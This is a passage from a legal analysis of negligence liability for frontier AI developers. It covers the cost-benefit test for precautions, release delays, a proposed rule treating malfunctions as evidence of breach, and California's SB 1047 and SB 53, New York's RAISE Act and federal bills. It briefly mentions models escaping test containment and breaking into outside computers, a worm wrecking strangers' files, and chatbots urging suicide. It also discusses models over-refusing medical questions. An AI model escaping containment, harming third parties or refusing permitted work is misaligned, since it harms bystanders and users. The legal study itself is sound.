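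The plaintiff can also base the claim on a cheaper precaution. Suppose that having an engineer check the network settings before each test costs $400,000 a year and removes a tenth of the risk. That prevents $800,000 of expected harm, so the developer should have done it, even if full isolation was not worth the price. The plaintiff would have to prove that the check would have prevented the accident. That should not be difficult if the cause was a misconfiguration like Anthropic's, because the check is meant to find that kind of fault.

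Framing the claim this way also weakens the defense of custom, because at least Anthropic and OpenAI meant to contain their models and failed. The developers were not following a custom of testing hacking skills on the open internet. A developer could still argue that such frequent failures show containment is hard, and the plaintiff would reply that they show the companies had not checked their work. If the missing check was quick and cheap, I expect most jurors would side with the plaintiff.

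### A harder case: delaying a release

Suppose instead that a developer releases a model after the usual few weeks of testing, and a terrorist group uses it to plan an attack. The victims argue that the company should have waited three more months, though no rival would have done so.

Courts usually ask how a defendant carried out an activity, and rarely whether it should have done so at all. A carmaker may be negligent for fitting bad brakes, but no jury decides whether it should sell cars. One reason is that jurors see one accident and little of the activity's benefit to everyone else. Another is that a finding against the activity itself could close a whole industry, and judges regard that as a decision for legislatures. In 1983 the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.*, allowed a jury to consider whether an above-ground swimming pool was too dangerous to sell even if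 nobody could design a safer one. The state's legislature restricted that kind of claim four years later.

A delay is less drastic than a ban but raises many of the same questions. Suppose waiting three months would cost the developer $500 million in profit and its users $1 billion in benefits, and the possible catastrophe would cause $200 billion in harm. Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. The plaintiffs' expert testifies that three months of work would have cut the chance from 2 to 1 percent, preventing $2 billion of expected harm. The developer's expert testifies that it would have cut the chance from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, preventing $200 million. There is no record of similar catastrophes that could prove either expert wrong, and jurors who have just heard about a real disaster may overestimate how likely it had looked beforehand.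 METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would have supported a low figure for that company as of July 2026.

The benefits are just as contested. Ramakrishnan argues that general-purpose models give society large benefits for which developers are not paid, and that a liability rule that ignores those benefits can drive useful products off the market, as has probably happened with some vaccines. An English court took the opposite view in 1880, holding that if the reward from using a dangerous machine will not pay for the damage it causes, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan also warns against asking whether AI development in general is good for society. Releasing a model that diagnoses illnesses may be worthwhile even if releasing a fully autonomous agent is not.

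Part of the developer's loss may not count as a loss to society, because a rival gains much of it if customers switch during the delay. The delay may also achieve little, because terrorists could use the rival's model. Victims would then have trouble proving that waiting would have protected them. Custom is not conclusive, but a custom of releasing quickly can still help a developer because it makes one company's delay less useful. This argument does not apply if the harm came from a flaw specific to the developer's model, such as a tendency to encourage suicide.

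Waiting also prevents nothing unless somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. The plaintiffs would do better to name a particular test that the developer skipped. On the same figures, a two-week test would cost about $230 million in delay, and it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. Courts are also used to judging this kind of precaution.

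A judge might keep the case from the jury. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers owed no duty to prevent workers from spreading COVID-19 to their families, partly because of the burden such a duty would place on the community. A developer could ask for a similar ruling that it owes the public no duty to delay a release. Ramakrishnan would have judges screen claims more strictly when liability might suppress useful abilities, but not so strictly that developers are never accountable for those abilities.

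### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

In both the easy case and the hard one, the plaintiff has to identify a missing precaution and address the fact that nobody else took it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction proposal would remove both requirements, because a clear malfunction would itself be enough evidence of breach for a jury to find for the plaintiff.

Ramakrishnan reasons that a serious malfunction usually happens because the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. Many states already let a plaintiff use a product's obvious malfunction as evidence that it was defective. Negligence law has a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, but some versions require the plaintiff to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this requirement is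 a poor guide for AI and prefers the version based on whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

Malfunction could be defined more precisely in two ways. Under the first definition, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a person would and does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a user's or third party's clear safety expectation. Both would cover a chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide. The 2026 break-ins fit the second better. A person who honestly believed that a target was simulated might not be guilty of a crime, but every company expects that an AI developer's tests will not break into its computers.

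Custom would matter less under this rule. The developer could still show that its testing matched its rivals', and jurors could accept that as proof of reasonable care. But the developer could no longer end the case early because the plaintiff had found no precaution that anyone used. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it was not negligent and would lose if jurors thought the evidence evenly balanced.

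Custom would still affect how strong the inference is. Suppose that careless developers' chatbots encourage suicide in four out of every million conversations with vulnerable users, and careful developers' chatbots do so in one. If careless developers' chatbots handle half of these conversations, they account for 80 percent of the incidents. If they handle only a fifth, they account for 50 percent, and an incident alone does not make carelessness more likely than not. The inference is therefore most convincing to jurors who already think much of the industry is careless.

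Ramakrishnan takes seriously the objection that the rule would make plaintiffs less likely to investigate. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence uncovers internal documents, and the resulting publicity can deter a company more than damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make someone with a strong claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs would also still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of bad conduct can increase damages. The early chatbot suits support this, since several include detailed allegations about rushed testing.

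Another objection is that malfunctions are hard to distinguish from reasonable answers. Ramakrishnan describes a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, asks how it might respond to a depressed person, and uses what he learns to kill himself. Few people would call the chatbot's answers a malfunction. A chatbot that gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis is a closer case, because competent doctors do the same. If courts applied the rule to such cases, developers would have a reason to make their models refuse too many medical questions.

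R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that courts should require plaintiffs to identify a specific design choice, a foreseeable risk, a reasonable precaution and a causal link before they can bring a claim. The think tank worries that almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision, so a loose rule would push developers to restrict lawful information. It also wants courts to consider whether users deliberately defeated a model's safeguards. Ramakrishnan's rule could accommodate that last point, since a model has not malfunctioned as clearly when a determined user has tricked it. The two positions are harder to reconcile on proof. The R Street test would protect developers from weak claims, but it would also defeat some strong ones, because the plaintiff often cannot know which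 precaution was missing until the developer hands over its records.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. If a developer took every worthwhile precaution and its agent still destroyed a stranger's files, the stranger would get nothing under ordinary negligence law. The malfunction rule would let a jury compensate her, but only by inferring carelessness that may never have occurred.

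## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care in California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted a statutory standard of care for frontier developers. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 at first required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In August, shortly before the final votes, Wiener replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Industry custom would have mattered much more under the reasonable care standard than under the reasonable assurance requirement.

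### What the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to anyone who trained such a model further using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had taken roughly 10²⁵ operations, so the bill mostly concerned models not yet built.

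The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. Harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

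Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

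Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. People injured by a model would still have relied on tort law, which the bill expressly left in place. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability under the bill to customers.

### The wording before and after August 2024

"Reasonable assurance" was itself a compromise. Early versions of the bill excused a developer from most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The June 5 version excused a developer that could "provide reasonable assurance" that its model had no such capability. Later that month, the Assembly committee removed the exemption and wrote the assurance standard into the protocol that every covered developer had to adopt.

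The committee's text defined "reasonable assurance" only as "not mean[ing] full certainty or practical certainty," which ruled out the strictest reading but set no minimum. A court might have looked to other fields that use the phrase. Financial auditors use it for a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts contain no material errors, and American nuclear regulators license power plants on "reasonable assurance" that they adequately protect the public. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the assurance requirement as still part of the bill in July.

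| Requirement | June 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the protocol | Provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Specify protections that, if successfully implemented, would meet the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
| Testing | Identify tests and results "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model poses no such risk | Identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether it does |
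| Safeguards before release | "Implement reasonable safeguards" against critical harm | "Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against it |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that the model can cause or enable critical harm | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable critical harm |
| Guidance on judging care | None | Four considerations, "relevant but not conclusive" |

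The change to reasonable care left the ban on risky releases almost intact. The ban depended on the model's risk, not the developer's conduct. Read literally, it would have applied even to a developer that had taken every sensible precaution and still released a model with an unreasonable risk. A court might have narrowed the ban by judging the risk on what the developer should have known at the time, but the text did not settle the point.

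### What the difference means in practice

Reasonable assurance concerns the result, so a developer must have good reasons to believe that its model is safe enough, and it cannot comply if current science does not provide them. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. A developer complies by doing what a reasonable company would have done, even if nobody knows whether the model is safe.

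Suppose a developer uses the best tests that exist to check whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts think one in ten models at this level of ability could, and the tests catch 70 percent of the dangerous ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and the tests would catch 70 of them. The other 30 would pass, along with the 900 harmless ones, so a model that passes still has about a 3 percent chance of being dangerous (30 in 930).

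Under the June wording, the developer would have had to argue that being 97 percent sure was reasonable assurance. If a court thought a 3 percent chance was too high for a weapon that could kill thousands, the developer could not have written an adequate protocol, however hard it tried, until better tests existed.

Under the August wording, the developer has met the testing requirement, since no reasonable company can run a test that does not exist. But it may still be careless in what it does after testing. Suppose that if the model is dangerous, there is a 10 percent chance that someone would use it for an attack that causes $50 billion in harm. After accounting for the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected harm from releasing it is about $160 million. If checking the identity of users who ask about dangerous biology would cost $20 million and halve the risk, it would prevent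 about $80 million in expected harm. Under the Hand formula, a developer that omitted this check would be negligent even if its testing was the best in the world.

The reasonable assurance and reasonable care versions of SB 1047 both referred to "unreasonable" risk, which depends on costs and benefits, and neither required proof that a model was harmless. They differed mainly in how they treated uncertainty. Under the assurance standard, a gap in scientific knowledge counted against the developer, while under the care standard it did so only if a reasonable company would have filled the gap or held back because of it.

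The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care also affects how much a developer gains by showing that its rivals' tests are no better than its own. If no company's tests can rule out a danger, this comparison would have been little help to a developer that had to provide reasonable assurance, because equally weak tests give no one a reason for confidence. Under reasonable care, it is decent evidence that the developer's testing was reasonable.

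### Four considerations for judging care

The final bill listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, "in quality and implementation", was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigor of its work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risk of critical harm.

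SB 1047 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive". One was how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of its rivals, and treating that comparison as relevant but not conclusive is almost exactly the T.J. Hooper rule. A court could find a developer careless because its protocol was poor, even if every other developer's was equally weak, and a developer with the best protocol in the industry could also lose.

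The bill was more specific than the common law about whose custom mattered. Its reference to "comparably powerful models" would have limited the comparison mostly to the leading frontier developers, leaving out many of the 20 signers of the Seoul commitments. The attorney general could have demanded every covered developer's unredacted protocol and audit reports, so the state could have learned far more about the industry's practices than a private plaintiff usually can. It is less clear how much of its rivals' confidential material a defendant would have been allowed to see.

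An earlier version of the bill gave custom more force, but only against developers. According to an April 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's list of relevant guidance then included precautions and testing procedures "undertaken by developers of comparable models". Developers had to implement all the guidance the bill covered until the Assembly committee deleted that requirement in June. A precaution common among a developer's rivals could therefore have become compulsory, whereas in negligence law omitting such a precaution is only evidence of carelessness.

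The final bill required a developer to "consider industry best practices" and applicable guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a state agency and other reputable standard-setting organizations. A developer could consider a practice and reject it, though it would have needed a good reason if an accident followed. It also had to review its protocol every year in light of industry best practices, so it could not rely indefinitely on one that was adequate when written.

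### Anthropic's two letters

According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, many of the amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had happened. Under the bill, the state could sue a developer for large penalties because its tests did not provide reasonable assurance, at a time when best practices in AI safety were "the subject of original scientific research." Anthropic said its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety framework, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product.

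Anthropic instead wanted a deterrence approach, in which developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic also suggested that the quality of the protocol be a factor in deciding whether the developer had exercised reasonable care, and the legislature adopted that suggestion.

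SB 1047 did not adopt all of Anthropic's proposals. One that it left out would have made a developer share liability if its protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". On its own, that test would have made custom much more important, because a developer that matched the best current practice could have argued strongly that it was not liable. Under the bill's four considerations, a court could have found the best current practice inadequate.

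In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic called the amended bill "halfway between" the original and its own proposal. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It listed "clarifying the standard of care" as one benefit, because the bill tied a developer's liability for foreseeable misuse to the quality of its protocol. It still worried about the power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and about auditors, who would have to assess compliance with requirements that included the words "reasonable care."

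### Too strict, or too weak?

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every potential harm. The new wording, "reasonable care", made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk, and it used the most common standard in tort law. Wiener said that he had accepted very reasonable amendments and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

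Many opponents were not satisfied. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI argued that the bill would drive companies out of California and that regulation should be left to Congress to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Wiener called the first point a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they were headquartered. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the standards and evaluations the bill relied on were significantly underdeveloped.

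The Democrats' objection was strong against the reasonable assurance standard, which a developer might have been unable to meet with existing tests. It was weaker against reasonable care, because the law does not expect a company to use methods that nobody has. Developers would still have had to guess which of several immature methods a court would later consider reasonable, but they already face that problem in negligence law.

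Some critics misstated what the bill required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a letter in which researchers at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to achieve the degree of certainty they thought the bill demanded. The bill then required only reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. Brookings says such claims probably helped get the standard removed.

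Supporters mildly regretted the change. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that the compromises weakened the bill's protections somewhat, but that it was still by far the best light-touch bill supporters would ever get. Brookings expected "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", because reasonable assurance had probably demanded more of developers, while reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. I think that is about right, although precedents about tugboats and bathtub doors give developers only limited guidance on how long to test a model.

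### How much the change mattered

Developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under negligence law, so the amended standard did not change how they had to act. Brookings concluded that the bill largely clarified this existing duty. The bill mainly added rules on who could enforce the duty, when, and with what evidence.

A negligence suit needs an injured plaintiff, but SB 1047 would have let the attorney general act on an imminent threat to public safety. The final text was broader than Brookings described when it wrote that, after the amendments, the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Civil penalties would have been available for a violation that caused a death, an injury or property damage of any size, or that posed an imminent threat. Anthropic noticed that the provision on court orders had no such limit. Calvin pointed out that California courts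 grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so the state would not have won them easily.

The penalties were small compared with the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that spent $100 million on that computing power would have faced a penalty of at most $10 million for a first violation, though the state could also have sought damages.

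In the worm case, the bill's ban on risky releases would probably not have applied, because the worm escaped from a test and the ban did not cover use solely for training or reasonable evaluation. But the duties that began before training would have applied, including the duty to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general would have had to show that weak containment created a risk of critical harm, not just of ordinary damage. If the state succeeded, the wrecked computers would have been enough to allow a penalty. The developer could have replied that its rivals tested their models in the same way, and the court would have treated that as relevant but not conclusive.

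The switch from assurance to care might have made its biggest difference in victims' negligence suits, which the bill did not mention. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute, the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, and the plaintiff belonged to the group the statute protected. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Under the June text, a victim might have used the presumption to prove negligence by showing that the developer's protocol gave no reasonable assurance. Under the final text, the presumption would have been nearly useless, because a victim who can prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care has already proved negligence.

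### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

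None of these objections concerned reasonable care. A law that kept the same standard but covered different models could have met most of them, though it would have regulated many more companies. The objection about small models also matters less in negligence law, which applies to developers of any size.

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on what should replace the bill, and the legislature took a different approach the next year.

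### Disclosure in California and New York

Newsom signed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Wiener's office described the bill as codifying the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

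According to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, lawmakers further narrowed SB 53 by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to the committee's July analysis, SB 53 with the committee's proposed amendments would require them only to disclose whether they could.

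SB 53 requires disclosure and requires developers to keep the promises they publish, but it does not set a duty of care. A developer could comply by promising weak tests and running them, and still be negligent if a reasonable company would have run better ones. Conversely, a developer that promises excellent tests and falls slightly short violates SB 53 even if its testing was reasonable. In a negligence suit, breaking its own policy would only be evidence against it, as in the Wal-Mart case.

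The statute may still affect what juries decide. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Plaintiffs can therefore compare the companies' published accounts of the same subjects, which makes it easier to prove a custom or to show that a defendant knew of one. A developer can use the same documents to show that it did what its rivals do.

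New York went through a similar change faster. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 1047's release ban, this provision restricted conduct rather than only requiring disclosure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended act sets no general duty of reasonable care. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, down from $10 million and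 $30 million.

### Proposals in Congress

Federal bills have come closer to setting a duty of care than the state laws that passed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let the federal government, states and injured people sue developers in federal court. A developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing a system or warning about its dangers, for breaking an express warranty, or for selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability on the last ground would be strict, so proof of industry custom would help a developer less. States could keep stronger protections.

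Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, took the opposite approach. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their systems with clients, provided the developer published the model's specifications and documentation. It would not protect reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill substitutes disclosure for liability on the theory that an informed professional can decide when to trust the system. This resembles Epstein's argument about people who deal with each other by contract, and it has the same weakness, because the patient or client did not read the documentation and had no part in the bargain.

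In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of a much larger bill that combined limits on state AI laws with new federal rules. It would impose a duty of care on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, and includes product liability claims like those in the AI LEAD Act. A duty to users would help the man who followed a chatbot's advice about his medicines, but not the owners of the computers that the worm wrecked, who would have to rely on the product liability claims or on state negligence law. Congress has not enacted any of the three proposals.
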